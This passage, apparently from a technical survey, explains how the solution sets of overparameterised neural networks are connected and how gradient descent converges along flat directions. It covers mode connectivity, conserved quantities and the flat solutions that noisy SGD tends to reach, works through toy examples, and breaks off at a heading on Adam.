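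*Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) describes how the solution set changes with width for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, one output and weight decay. Under weight decay, an optimal unit's incoming weights can point in only finitely many directions, which the data determine. An optimal network can then be described by a list of non-negative amounts, one for each direction, that together produce the best outputs. Without a limit on width, these lists form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays in the set. A network with m units allows only lists with at most m nonzero amounts, which can split the set into disconnected pieces.

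One example has inputs −√3 and √3, targets of 1 for both, a penalised bias and a penalty coefficient of 0.1. Three kinds of unit can be optimal. One uses only its bias and contributes equally to both samples, and the other two are each active on one sample. All optimal networks output 0.95 on both samples and have the same objective value. The result depends on two critical widths. The smallest width that reaches the best objective is m*, which is 1 here. The largest number of units in an optimal network whose contributions are linearly independent is M*, which is 2 here.

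| Width | In general | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| m* | Finitely many isolated solutions | 1 unit: a single solution, the constant 0.95 |
| At least m* + 1 | Paths join some solutions | 2 units: an arc on which both units share the constant |
| M* | At least one isolated solution | 2 units: also two isolated points with one unit per sample |
| At least M* + 1 | No isolated solutions, and each joins its reorderings | 3 units |
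| At least m* + M* or N + 1, whichever is smaller | One connected set | 3 units |

With three units, the two one-sample units can shrink together while the bias-only unit grows. The objective stays constant along this path, but the network's output rises from 0.475 to 0.95 at x = 0 and falls from about 4.35 to 0.95 at x = 10.

Kim and colleagues call this sequence the staircase of connectivity. They also extend Nguyen's result to weight decay, showing that all sublevel sets of the penalised objective are connected once m ≥ N + 1. For networks with K outputs, they prove that NK + 1 units are enough to guarantee a path from any point to any best solution along which the objective never rises. For 60,000 digit images and ten classes, that is 600,001 units. Kim and colleagues' setting does not satisfy Şimşek and colleagues' uniqueness assumption, but their proof that reordered solutions are connected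 uses the same idea of an empty position.

It is easiest to see how much weight decay shrinks the set in a network with one input and no biases. Eshima and Yamada (2026) wrote out the solutions for this case in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*. Units with positive incoming weights are active only on positive inputs, and units with negative incoming weights only on negative inputs, so the network has two slopes to fit, however many samples there are. A network with m hidden units has 2m parameters, so without weight decay these two constraints leave a solution set of 2m − 2 dimensions, which extends to infinity.

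Weight decay forces each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to have equal size. This removes one rescaling direction per unit, so the set of best solutions becomes bounded and its dimension falls to m − 2 for m units. With 1,000 units, it falls from 1,998 to 998. Three or more units give one connected set, with or without a moderate penalty. Two units give two separate pieces without the penalty and finitely many points with a moderate one.

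Too strong a penalty removes all the useful solutions. In Example B, replacing 0.1 with 1 or more leaves only v = w = 0. Eshima and Yamada prove that the same happens in wide networks if the output is divided by a factor that grows with width and the penalty doesn't shrink at least as fast as that factor grows. They trained a 1,024-unit network on data about yacht hulls, dividing its output by 1,024. When the decay coefficient exceeded 1/1,024, plain stochastic gradient descent drove the weights to zero, as predicted, but AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, did not. AdamW applies weight decay separately from its gradient step, so it doesn't minimise the penalised objective.

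Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, studied the solutions that the optimisers AdamW and Muon can reach. If AdamW converges, its weight decay limits the size of every weight. Muon, which is newer, limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the zero-loss solutions within either limit form a connected set if the network is wide enough. For Muon, they prove that four hidden units for each set of samples on which a unit can be active are enough. With 100 samples, two inputs and no bias, that is about 800 units, compared with 101 for connecting all solutions without a limit.

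In narrow networks, AdamW and Muon can reach separate pieces of the solution set. Zhang and colleagues' example has two units without biases and samples in opposite pairs, x and −x. Each unit can be active on at most one sample of a pair, so the two units have to divide the samples between them, and each division is a separate piece. In this example, every path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution changes the division, so at some point a sample gets an output of zero and the loss rises to at least ½.

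### Paths between separately trained networks

Researchers began testing connectivity on practical networks in 2018, when Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. built low-loss paths between networks trained from different random starts. This property is called mode connectivity, where a mode is a well-trained parameter setting. The usual measure of a path is its barrier, the largest amount by which the loss along the path exceeds a straight-line interpolation between the losses at its two ends.

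The simplest method is to put one bend in a straight line and train the bend point so that the loss is low along both segments. In Example B, the straight line from (2, ½) to (½, 2) has a barrier of 0.32. Bending it at (1, 1) lowers the barrier to 0.016, because two short segments follow the curve of solutions much more closely than one long one. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the paths found in 2018 as essentially flat in both training and test loss.

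Until recently, nearly all the evidence that the best solutions are connected came from image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended it to a diffusion model that generates pictures of flowers and to NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. Their method starts from one trained network and moves a few layers at a time towards a second, training briefly after each move to bring the loss back down. Averaging two independent sets of weights halves their variance, which makes the network hard to train, so the method also corrects the variance between steps. Moving all the layers at once failed, as did retraining with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. Some layers stopped slightly short of the second network's weights, so the paths end near that network rather than at it.

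*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applies an earlier version of this method to small models trained to add numbers modulo 97. Between two separately trained models, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, and ten repetitions gave similar results. The paper conjectures that all parameter settings with a loss below 0.0015 form one connected region. Ten successes make it unlikely that training often lands in separate regions, but there could still be separate regions that training rarely or never reaches.

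### Straight lines and matched units

A straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a high loss barrier, partly because their units can be in different orders. The earlier network 2·ReLU(x − ½) − 3·ReLU(x − 2), which outputs 1, 3 and 2 at x = 1, 2 and 3, computes the same function with its two units swapped. But halfway between the two versions, both units have bias −1¼ and outgoing weight −½, so the outputs are 0, −0.75 and −1.75 and the loss is 29.1. Reordering the second version's units to match the first makes the two networks identical, which removes the barrier.

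According to Yao and colleagues, the loss tends to stay low along a straight line between two trained networks in two situations. Either both networks continued training from the same partly trained checkpoint, or researchers first reordered the units of one network to match the other, usually by choosing the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, after suitable reordering, independently trained solutions lie in a single, roughly convex low-loss region. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that reordering is not always enough, because the merged network's activations can lose variance. Jordan and colleagues fixed this by renormalising the activations.

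Matching also seemed to need very wide networks. Ainsworth and colleagues could remove the barrier on CIFAR-10 only after widening ResNet-20, a small image network, 32-fold and VGG-16 four-fold. Many researchers assumed that width helped by providing more possible orderings. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that at such widths matching is unnecessary. They averaged the weights of two separately trained networks and measured how far accuracy fell below that of the originals:

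| Network | Width | Data | Drop without matching | Drop with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 16× | Handwritten digits | 0.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Fully connected | 16× | Clothing images | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| VGG-11 | 16× | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20 | 32× | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

Each figure averages three merges, and several have large standard deviations, so matching may not actually make the results worse. But random reordering didn't make them worse either.

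When the weights of two very wide networks are averaged, each network's weights respond very little to the features the other's produce, so the averaged network runs both computations side by side. Each layer halves the strength of both, so after three layers of weights the output is about an eighth of the sum of the two networks' outputs, or a quarter of their average. This shrinking doesn't change the predicted class, but it makes the confidence too low, so the loss stays high until the output is rescaled. Rescaling the output means enlarging the last layer's weights, so the low-loss path in parameter space is slightly curved.

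This separation depends on the weight matrices having low rank, which weight decay encourages. When Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, the averaged networks stopped working. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) combines the same mechanism with reordering to merge pre-trained models.

### Transformers and language models

Reordering units often leaves a barrier between transformers because they have other symmetries too. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also matched the attention heads and rotated the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. They compared heads by the products of their internal matrices, which the heads' symmetry leaves unchanged, so they did not need to match the matrices themselves. This gave straight paths with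 low or zero barriers between separately trained image transformers and between GPT-2 language models. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that reordering is enough for models that route each input to a few specialised subnetworks.

For GPT-2, the result depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues report that on a collection of books, the method of Theus and colleagues still left a barrier of about 0.4. They trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters on five text datasets and compared straight paths with paths that have one trained bend, after matching in both cases:

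| Optimiser | Barrier of the straight path | Barrier with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26–0.45 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Muon | 0.18–0.43 | 0.01–0.06 |

A barrier of 0.45 cuts the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token by about a third, and a barrier of 0.05 cuts it by about 5%. A one-bend path also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model, each with about 50 million parameters. The validation loss was between 3.52 and 3.55 at the five reported intermediate points, against 3.51 and 3.48 at the ends. So the separation that Zhang and colleagues proved for two-unit networks did not show up as a large barrier here.

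These models are tiny by current standards. Finding low-loss paths between separately trained models with billions of parameters would take much more computation. In practice, most people who merge models avoid this problem by starting from a shared pre-trained model.

### Why theorem and experiment concern different widths

Nguyen's theorem requires a first layer of 60,001 units for the 60,000 digit images. With 256 inputs, that layer alone would have 15.4 million parameters, whereas the baseline digit network has 67,210 in total. The shortfall is even larger for the small GPT-2 models, which have about 30 million parameters and processed about 983 million tokens in training. The theorem does not apply to any of these networks, so their low-loss paths do not confirm it.

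The theorem needs so much width because its conclusion is much stronger than what the experiments show. It covers every pair of parameter settings, including ones that training would never reach, and allows no increase in loss, so even a barrier of 0.01 counts as a disconnection. In the experiments, researchers test a few pairs of trained networks and accept a small barrier, often on validation data. Language models also stop training well above the lowest possible loss, so the experiments connect points in a sublevel set and provide little evidence about the best solutions.

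N + 1 units are sufficient but not always necessary. In Eshima and Yamada's one-input networks, three units connect the solutions for any number of samples. The best solutions can also form one connected set at m* + M* units, which may be far fewer than N + 1.

Some theorems apply to networks more like those in the experiments. According to *Model Merging*, sublevel sets of ReLU networks with one hidden layer are asymptotically connected, which means that the remaining barriers vanish as the width grows. Şimşek and colleagues describe a result by Kuditipudi and others that places a condition on the solutions instead of the width. If half of the units in each of two trained ReLU networks can be dropped without much increase in loss, a low-loss path made of straight segments joins the networks. More than half of the units in the third hidden layer of the baseline digit network were silent,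 so half of that layer can be dropped. Only about a third were silent in the second hidden layer, so there the condition would depend on whether the network can also do without some active units.

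## How gradient descent behaves when most directions are flat

Gradient descent does not follow a path of constant loss, even when the path connects two solutions. The slope of the loss along an exactly flat direction is zero, so the gradient has no component in that direction and does not push the weights either way along it. Wherever the gradient is not zero, it is perpendicular to the surface of nearby parameter settings with the same loss.

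Example A shows this if we train only its outgoing weights. Their gradient is a combination of the feature matrix's rows, (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 3), and the null vector (2, −1, −1) is perpendicular to both, so 2a₁ − a₂ − a₃ never changes during training. Training ends at (2/3, 7/6, 1/6) if it starts from (0, 0, 0), where this quantity is 0, and at (8/3, 1/6, −5/6) if it starts from (3, 0, 0), where it is 6. Both end points fit the data. For the same reason, a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it.

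### Why zero curvature does not slow training

On a bowl-shaped loss, the textbook guarantee for the speed of gradient descent depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In an overparameterised network that eigenvalue is zero at every solution, so the guarantee no longer implies any progress. But the weights do not need to move along flat directions to reduce the loss, so the speed depends on how large a gradient the remaining errors produce.

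The algebra is simplest if the loss is half the squared error, L = ½‖r‖², where r is the vector of NK errors. Its gradient is Jᵀr. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ (here λ has nothing to do with the learning coefficient). Then

‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr ≥ λ‖r‖² = 2λL.

For the squared loss L = ½‖r‖², where r is the vector of residuals and J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, the gradient satisfies ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2λL, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. If λ is positive, the gradient cannot be small while the loss is large. Flat directions do not weaken this bound. At a solution the Hessian is JᵀJ, which has a row for each of the P parameters, whereas JJᵀ has a row for each of the NK constraints. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the P − NK extra zero eigenvalues of JᵀJ correspond to flat directions, which do not affect λ. Liu and colleagues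 built a theory of overparameterised training on this inequality, a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. They point out that the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a curved solution set, so an analysis based on convexity would be unsuitable even close to a solution.

Exponential convergence follows in one line for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The weights move at velocity −∇L, so the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², which is at most −2λL. Therefore

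L(t) ≤ L(0)·e^(−2λt).

The inequality also limits how far the weights travel. Their speed is ‖∇L‖, and √L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖²/(2√L). For each unit of distance, √L therefore falls by ‖∇L‖/(2√L), which is at least √(λ/2). Since √L cannot fall below zero, the total distance is at most

√(2L(0)/λ).

In Example B, JJᵀ is the single number λ = v² + w². At the starting point (2, 0), the loss L(0) is ½ and λ is 4. Because λ only grows during training, the loss is at most ½e^(−8t), or 0.00017 at t = 1, even though one of the two Hessian eigenvalues at the solution is zero. The weights travel 0.49, within the distance bound of 0.5.

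The argument holds as long as λ stays above some positive value within that distance of the start. The weights cannot leave the region before the loss reaches zero, so the inequality also implies that the region contains a solution. For gradient descent with a small enough learning rate η, Liu and colleagues show that each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ, although this requires the inequality to hold in a larger region. They prove a similar result for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random part of the data.

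Small non-zero eigenvalues slow training. The linear model wx + b with inputs 1 and 1.01 has no flat directions, but its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.000025. With a learning rate of 0.25, about half the largest stable value, the part of the error that shrinks slowest takes about 110,000 steps to halve.

Training also slows down if the loss has zero curvature in some direction but is not exactly flat along it. If the loss is t⁴, gradient flow reduces it only as the inverse square of time. If the loss is |t|³, gradient flow reduces it as the inverse cube, the rate that Xu and Du proved for networks learning a single ReLU unit with more units than they need. We should expect a cubic loss in these networks because, when two ReLU units that jointly replace one unit point in slightly different directions, the network's error is proportional to the angle between them and occurs only on a wedge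 of inputs whose size is also proportional to that angle. The squared error averaged over inputs is therefore proportional to the cube of the angle. When the data are finite and λ is positive, the loss has no directions that are curvature-free but not flat, because every direction of zero curvature at a solution is then tangent to the solution set.

### When the inequality fails

JJᵀ has NK rows and rank at most P, so λ is zero everywhere if P is smaller than NK. For the baseline digit network, P is smaller than NK.

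Liu and colleagues show that wherever λ is zero, some choice of targets gives a zero gradient at a non-zero loss. For example, if Example B gains a second sample with input 2 and target 3, no value of vw fits both samples, and training stops at vw = 1.4 with a loss of 0.1. If the second target is 2 instead, λ is still zero, but the loss falls exponentially because the errors have no component in the direction that J cannot correct. A positive λ is therefore sufficient but not necessary for fast training.

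λ can be zero at some parameter settings even when P ≥ NK. Counting equations suggests that these settings form a set with P − NK + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space. In Example B, that set is a single point, the origin. Gradient flow from any start with v = −w, such as (1, −1), reaches the origin and stops there with a loss of ½. From a start close to that line, it spends a long time near the origin but still ends at a solution. With ReLU, the set can be much larger than the count suggests, because J is zero throughout the region where all units are silent.

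More surplus parameters tend to reduce the number of steps gradient descent needs. That number grows with the condition number of JJᵀ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, because the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate and the smallest limits progress. For a Jacobian with independent Gaussian entries, Liu and colleagues cite an upper bound on the average logarithm of this ratio. With 1,000 constraints, the bound is 17.4 for 1,001 parameters, 6.4 for 2,000 and 5.2 for 10,000, so most of the gain comes from the first doubling. Real Jacobians are not random, so the example only illustrates the trend.

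For models with too few parameters to fit their data exactly, Liu and colleagues require the inequality to hold only where the loss is above some threshold ε. Gradient descent then reaches ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), whatever the shape of the loss below ε. They conjecture that very large models satisfy this weaker condition.

### Very wide networks barely move

To prove that gradient descent trains a network to zero loss, theorists have to ensure that λ stays positive along the whole path. The most common method is to make the network so wide that its Jacobian J, and therefore the neural tangent kernel JJᵀ, hardly changes during training.

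In the version by Liu and colleagues, the weights start as independent standard normal numbers, each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the previous layer's width, and the activations are smooth. They expect the result to hold for ReLU but do not prove it. They also assume that λ is positive at the start, which other work has proved for infinitely wide networks on non-degenerate data. Under these conditions, within any fixed distance of the start, the second derivatives of the outputs shrink as 1/√m, and so does the most λ can change. The width needed to guarantee this grows steeply with the distance. Doubling the distance multiplies the required width by 256 for one hidden layer and by about a million for three.

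A network of m copies of Example B, all feeding one output, shows why each weight in a wide network barely moves. The output is (v₁w₁ + … + vₘwₘ)/√m, and the target is 1. Suppose the output starts at 0 and the average of vⱼ² + wⱼ² starts at 2, which is typical of standard normal weights. JJᵀ equals that average, so the weights travel a total distance of at most 0.71 at any width. This movement is spread over 2m weights, so each changes very little when m is large.

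That conclusion depends on dividing by √m. If the output is the plain average, with m in place of √m, λ starts at 2/m and the weights have to travel much further:

| Units | Rise in λ, dividing by √m | Typical change per weight | Rise in λ, dividing by m | Typical change per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.47 | 41% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 41% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.005 | 41% | 0.47 |

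A network's output can be the sum over its m hidden units divided by √m, or their plain average. Both versions have the same number of parameters, constraints and flat directions, but they train differently. Dividing by √m gives lazy training, in which the network behaves like a linear model in its parameters and, as Huang and Deng describe, its features change little. With the plain average, the learning rate has to grow with the width to keep the same training speed, and the hidden units change substantially however many there are. The size of the starting weights also matters, as Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*.

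Practical networks usually change their features during training. In the baseline digit network, for example, many units became inactive, which a nearly constant Jacobian would not allow. The lazy-training proofs therefore show that gradient descent can succeed, but they don't explain how it succeeds in such networks. Liu and colleagues note that keeping λ away from zero is enough for exponential convergence, even if JJᵀ is not nearly constant.

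### Conserved quantities

The gradient is zero along flat directions, so training should preserve something about the starting point. In Example B, gradient flow preserves v² − w². It changes v at the rate −rw and w at the rate −rv, where r = vw − 1, so v² − w² changes at the rate −2rvw + 2rvw = 0.

From (2, 0), the difference v² − w² is 4. Combined with vw = 1, this gives v⁴ − 4v² − 1 = 0, so v² = 2 + √5 and training ends at about (2.06, 0.49). A start at (0, 2) leads to (0.49, 2.06), and one at (−2, 0) leads to (−2.06, −0.49). Each end point is close to the solution nearest its start but not equal to it; for (2, 0), the nearest solution is about (2.11, 0.47).

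The starting point also determines the sharpness of the minimum. The non-zero eigenvalue at the solution is √(D² + 4), where D is the conserved difference. It is 4.47 for a start at (2, 0) and about 100 for a start at (10, 0), although both runs have one constraint and one flat direction.

*Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) notes that ReLU networks have a similar quantity for every hidden unit, ‖w‖² + b² − ‖a‖², where w is the unit's incoming weights, b its bias and a its outgoing weights. A small rescaling of the unit moves these parameters in the direction (w, b, −a) without changing the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to that direction. The quantity increases fastest in the same direction, so gradient flow cannot change it.

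Not every symmetry produces a conserved quantity. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that a quantity is conserved for every dataset exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to the loss gradient on every possible sample. Each independent conserved quantity therefore gives an independent symmetry. The paper's example of a symmetry without a conserved quantity is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which has four symmetry directions but only three independent conserved quantities. The fourth direction rotates the two hidden units into each other, and following it leads round a closed loop. A conserved quantity matching this direction would have to increase all the way round the loop, so it could not return to its starting value.

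Gradient descent takes finite steps, which break these laws slightly. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, shows that one step multiplies the difference v² − w² in Example B by exactly 1 − η²r². The difference shrinks whenever the error is non-zero and the step is not too large, and it stops changing at a solution. Starting from (2, 0):

| Learning rate | Final v² − w² | End point | Non-zero eigenvalue there |
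|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 3.94 | (2.04, 0.49) | 4.42 |
| 0.4 | 3.06 | (1.83, 0.55) | 3.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | (1.46, 0.68) | 2.61 |

Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only at a minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.5 this limit is 4, so the run could not have settled where gradient flow ends. Its error changed sign several times, and each large error reduced the difference until the weights reached a flatter part of the solution curve.

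For small steps, the conservation laws hold approximately. *Transformative or Conservative* (2025) proves that under stochastic gradient descent, the error in a conserved quantity grows at most in proportion to η² times the number of steps, where η is the learning rate. Taking ten times as many steps, each ten times smaller, reduces this bound tenfold. The proof assumes bounded gradients, which deep networks do not guarantee, but the errors in the paper's experiments were small. When neural networks are trained at large learning rates, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian often stays near 2/η while the weights oscillate, and the approximation can then break down. Separately, noise can make the weights drift along the solution set after the loss has reached its minimum.

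### What spare units do to the curvature

A zero eigenvalue does not affect the speed of gradient descent, but extra units also change the non-zero eigenvalues. Sareen and colleagues calculated this change by starting at a zero-loss minimum of a network with no spare units and splitting one hidden unit into c copies, each with a fraction of the original unit's outgoing weights.

Their theorem states that the non-zero eigenvalues of the new Hessian are those of K^½HK^½, where H is the old Hessian and K is a diagonal matrix. The diagonal entry of K is c for each divided weight, the sum of the squared fractions for each copied weight (1/c if the fractions are equal), and 1 for every other weight. Such a change, known as diagonal preconditioning, has a similar effect to giving each weight its own learning rate.

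Suppose a unit has one incoming weight with curvature 16 and one outgoing weight with curvature 1, and the two do not interact. Two equal copies change the curvatures to 8 and 2, which cuts the condition number from 16 to 4. Four equal copies make both curvatures 4, which gives the lowest possible condition number, 1. The product of the curvatures is 16 each time. Sareen and colleagues prove that if the unit has as many divided weights as copied ones, equal fractions preserve this product and unequal fractions raise it. With fractions of 0.9 and 0.1, the curvatures become 13.1 and 2, with a product of about 26.

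Splitting a unit can also make training harder. Suppose the incoming weight has curvature 1 and the outgoing weight has curvature 16. Splitting the unit into two copies and halving the outgoing weights changes these curvatures to ½ and 32, which raises the condition number from 16 to 64. A ReLU network can avoid this by halving the incoming weights instead. But if the steep and shallow directions each mix the two weights equally, either choice raises the condition number from 16 to about 26. Sareen and colleagues found that the Hessian eigenvectors of trained networks line up with individual weights more than random directions do, which makes it more plausible that splitting can improve the condition number.

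In a direct test of the predictions, a network with three hidden units was trained to reproduce one with two, and the measured eigenvalues agreed with the predicted ones to within 0.2%. Further experiments used networks up to 16 times as wide as those that generated their targets. The largest eigenvalue, the condition number and the number of training steps all fell as width increased. Conditioning improved similarly for convolutional networks, small transformers and networks trained directly on house prices and CIFAR-10.

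These experiments agree with the theorem but do not establish that splitting units made training faster. The fully connected networks used a scheme that adjusts the weights and learning rates to the width, which could also have sped up training. Sareen and colleagues computed only the 100 largest eigenvalues (50 for the transformers), so the condition numbers probably leave out many smaller non-zero eigenvalues. Their theorem shows that well-conditioned minima exist, but not that gradient descent finds them, and it applies exactly only at zero loss.

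Their second result concerns the chance that random starting weights already have a loss within ε of a minimum. They compare a network of m units with one of m + 1, for one input and one output, with weights drawn uniformly between −1/√m and 1/√m. The chance grows by a factor of at least

0.156 · A · (m + 1)² · ((m + 1)/m)ᵐ · (ε/C)^¼,

where A is the sum of the absolute outgoing weights at the minimum. The last factor comes from a direction in which the two copies' incoming weights separate and the loss grows only as the fourth power of the distance, with a coefficient of at most C. If A = 1, C = 1 and ε = 0.0001, one extra unit multiplies the chance by at least 4.9 when m = 10. When m = 2 the factor is 0.32, so the bound does not guarantee any increase.

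The chance of starting next to a minimum remains tiny. For the ten-unit network, it is about 10⁻²⁸ if the product of the Hessian eigenvalues is 1, so a fivefold increase hardly matters. Successful training therefore cannot depend on starting there. Part of the increase comes from drawing the wider network's weights from a narrower range. The calculation also assumes that the smaller network's minima are isolated, so strictly it covers only the first spare unit.

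### Hard targets with no bad valleys

The number of flat directions, P − NK, does not depend on the targets, but the difficulty of training does. Corlouer and colleagues describe this dependence in linear networks, which learn the strongest components of the target first. In a network with one hidden layer, a component of strength s has a size u that grows from a small starting value at the rate du/dt = 2u(s − u). Starting from u = 0.001, a component of strength 3 reaches half its final size at t = 1.3, and one of strength 1 does so at t = 3.5. Starting from u = 0.000001 delays the weaker component to t = 6.9. Between these transitions, the loss stays on a plateau while the weights are near a saddle point. Corlouer and colleagues found that the noise of stochastic gradient descent changes how long the transitions take but not their order.

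Gradient descent cannot learn some targets in any reasonable time, even in a landscape without bad valleys. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs step by step through a tree of multiplications. They proved that whenever such a network can represent the target exactly, any weights that do not fit it exactly can be moved to a lower loss along a path on which the loss never rises.

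The same networks can represent parity, the function that is 1 when an odd number of the inputs in some subset are 1. But if the subset is unknown, gradient descent cannot learn parity in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, n, and this is also true for ordinary neural networks. For tree tensor networks, Furman and colleagues trace the difficulty to saddle points where the loss is flat to a very high order. When the loss is expanded around a half-learned solution, the first term that can lower it has order at least n/2. With 40 inputs, a step of size 0.1 therefore changes the loss by roughly 10⁻²⁰, so a path to lower loss exists but the gradient is too small for gradient descent to find it.

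This is consistent with the exponential convergence of wide networks, because that result concerns a finite training set. A sufficiently wide network can quickly fit parity labels on a few thousand samples without learning the parity function. There are 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, so a network would need more than 2ⁿ parameters to have more parameters than constraints on all of them. For 20-bit inputs, that is over a million.

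## Which solution training settles on

Without noise, gradient descent stops at the first solution it reaches, because the gradient there is zero. For very small steps, the conserved quantities determine which solution it reaches. If the gradients stay noisy, the weights keep moving after the loss has stopped falling, and over thousands of steps they can drift a long way along the solution set.

### Drift in Example B

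Example B has loss (1 − vw)², and its solutions lie on the curve vw = 1. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes v to v − gw and w to w − gv, where g = 2η(vw − 1) is twice the learning rate times the current error. When we square both new weights and subtract, the terms containing vw cancel:

(v − gw)² − (w − gv)² = (1 − g²)(v² − w²).

This is the identity by Hofmann from before, where the factor was 1 − η²r² because the loss was half the squared error.

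In the earlier run from (2, 0), with a learning rate of 0.05 for this loss, the error falls below 0.01 in nine steps. By then v² − w² has shrunk from 4 to 3.94, and it stops changing because g is almost zero. Hofmann shows that for small learning rates the total shrinkage is proportional to η, so there is none under gradient flow, the limit as η goes to zero.

With label noise, the target at each step is 1 plus a fresh random number ξ with mean zero. The identity still holds exactly, with g = 2η(vw − 1 − ξ). This g never settles at zero, and because the identity contains only g², positive and negative values of g both shrink the difference between v² and w². If g is equally likely to be positive or negative, a step raises v² by g²w² on average and w² by g²v², so the smaller weight gains more. The pull back towards the curve vw = 1 then shrinks both weights.

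With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and η = 0.05, the expected path is:

| Steps after reaching the curve | (v, w) | v² − w² | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.04, 0.49) | 3.94 | 8.8 |
| about 5,600 | (1.55, 0.64) | 2 | 5.7 |
| about 11,700 | (1.27, 0.79) | 1 | 4.5 |
| about 32,300 | (1.03, 0.98) | 0.1 | 4.0 |

The Hessian trace at a solution is 2(v² + w²). It is about 8.9 where gradient flow converges and 4, its lowest value on the curve, at the balanced point (1, 1).

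Training took nine steps to reach the curve and thousands to move along it. Near the balanced point the difference shrinks by a fraction of about 4η²s² per step, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. Halving η therefore doubles the number of steps needed to reach the curve and quadruples the number needed to drift along it.

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy because each step uses a random batch of samples. If the network fits every sample exactly, every sample's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears and the drift it causes stops. The drift continues only if the labels change from step to step or the network cannot fit all of them. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* studies training with noise-free labels and very small steps. In that case, training ends at the solution closest to the random starting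 point.

### Label noise and the Hessian trace

In Example B the drift lowers the Hessian trace, and this holds generally under suitable conditions. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) summarises the proofs. In 2020 Blanc and others proved that label-noise SGD with squared loss moves away from a solution exactly when the trace is not at a local minimum within the solution set. Damian and others extended this in 2021 to constant learning rates, other smooth losses and SGD with momentum. In the same year Zhiyuan Li and others found an equation that tracks the weights for the whole drift. SGD takes on the order of 1/η steps to reach the solution set and on the order of 1/η² steps to move along it. The earlier analyses covered fewer steps, so they missed most of the movement.

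A short calculation shows where the trace comes from. Several authors have shown that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

L + (η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient).

On the solution set the first term is constant, so only the second can change. Label noise ξ on a sample produces the gradient −2ξ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output on that sample. If the noise has the same variance s² on every sample, the average squared length of these gradients is 4s² times the average of ‖∇f‖². The Hessian trace at a solution is also proportional to the average of ‖∇f‖², so reducing the average squared gradient length also reduces the trace. The calculation assumes a single network output and equal noise variance across samples. The dispute over whether SGD favours flat solutions is about what happens when these assumptions fail.

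### Large steps exclude sharp solutions

Even without noise, a large learning rate restricts which solutions training can settle on, because a solution is stable only if its largest Hessian eigenvalue is below 2/η. In Example B the only non-zero eigenvalue equals the trace, so the end point of gradient flow becomes unstable when η exceeds 0.22, and every solution is unstable when η exceeds 0.5.

When a solution's eigenvalue is above the limit, the weights oscillate away from that solution, and the oscillation also lowers the eigenvalue. Hofmann calculated that an eigenvalue starting slightly above the limit finishes about as far below it, so the weights settle inside the stable region rather than at its edge.

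When the hidden unit is nonlinear, the limit can also affect how the unit responds to its input. Suppose a tanh unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v has to output 1 for the input 1. The solutions are v = 1/tanh(w). For the squared loss, the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalue at these solutions is smallest when w ≈ 1.22, where it is 1.66. It rises towards 2 for large w, where the unit is saturated (almost constant), and grows without bound as w approaches zero. With η below 1, the saturated solutions are stable. With η = 1.1, only solutions with w between 0.97 and 1.80 are stable, and with η above 1.21 none are.

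In real networks the largest eigenvalue often rises during full-batch training until instability stops it at 2/η, so gradient descent does not move toward flat regions by itself. Huang and Deng note that batch noise usually keeps the eigenvalue lower, so SGD tends to find flatter solutions than full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate.

### Adam lowers a different measure

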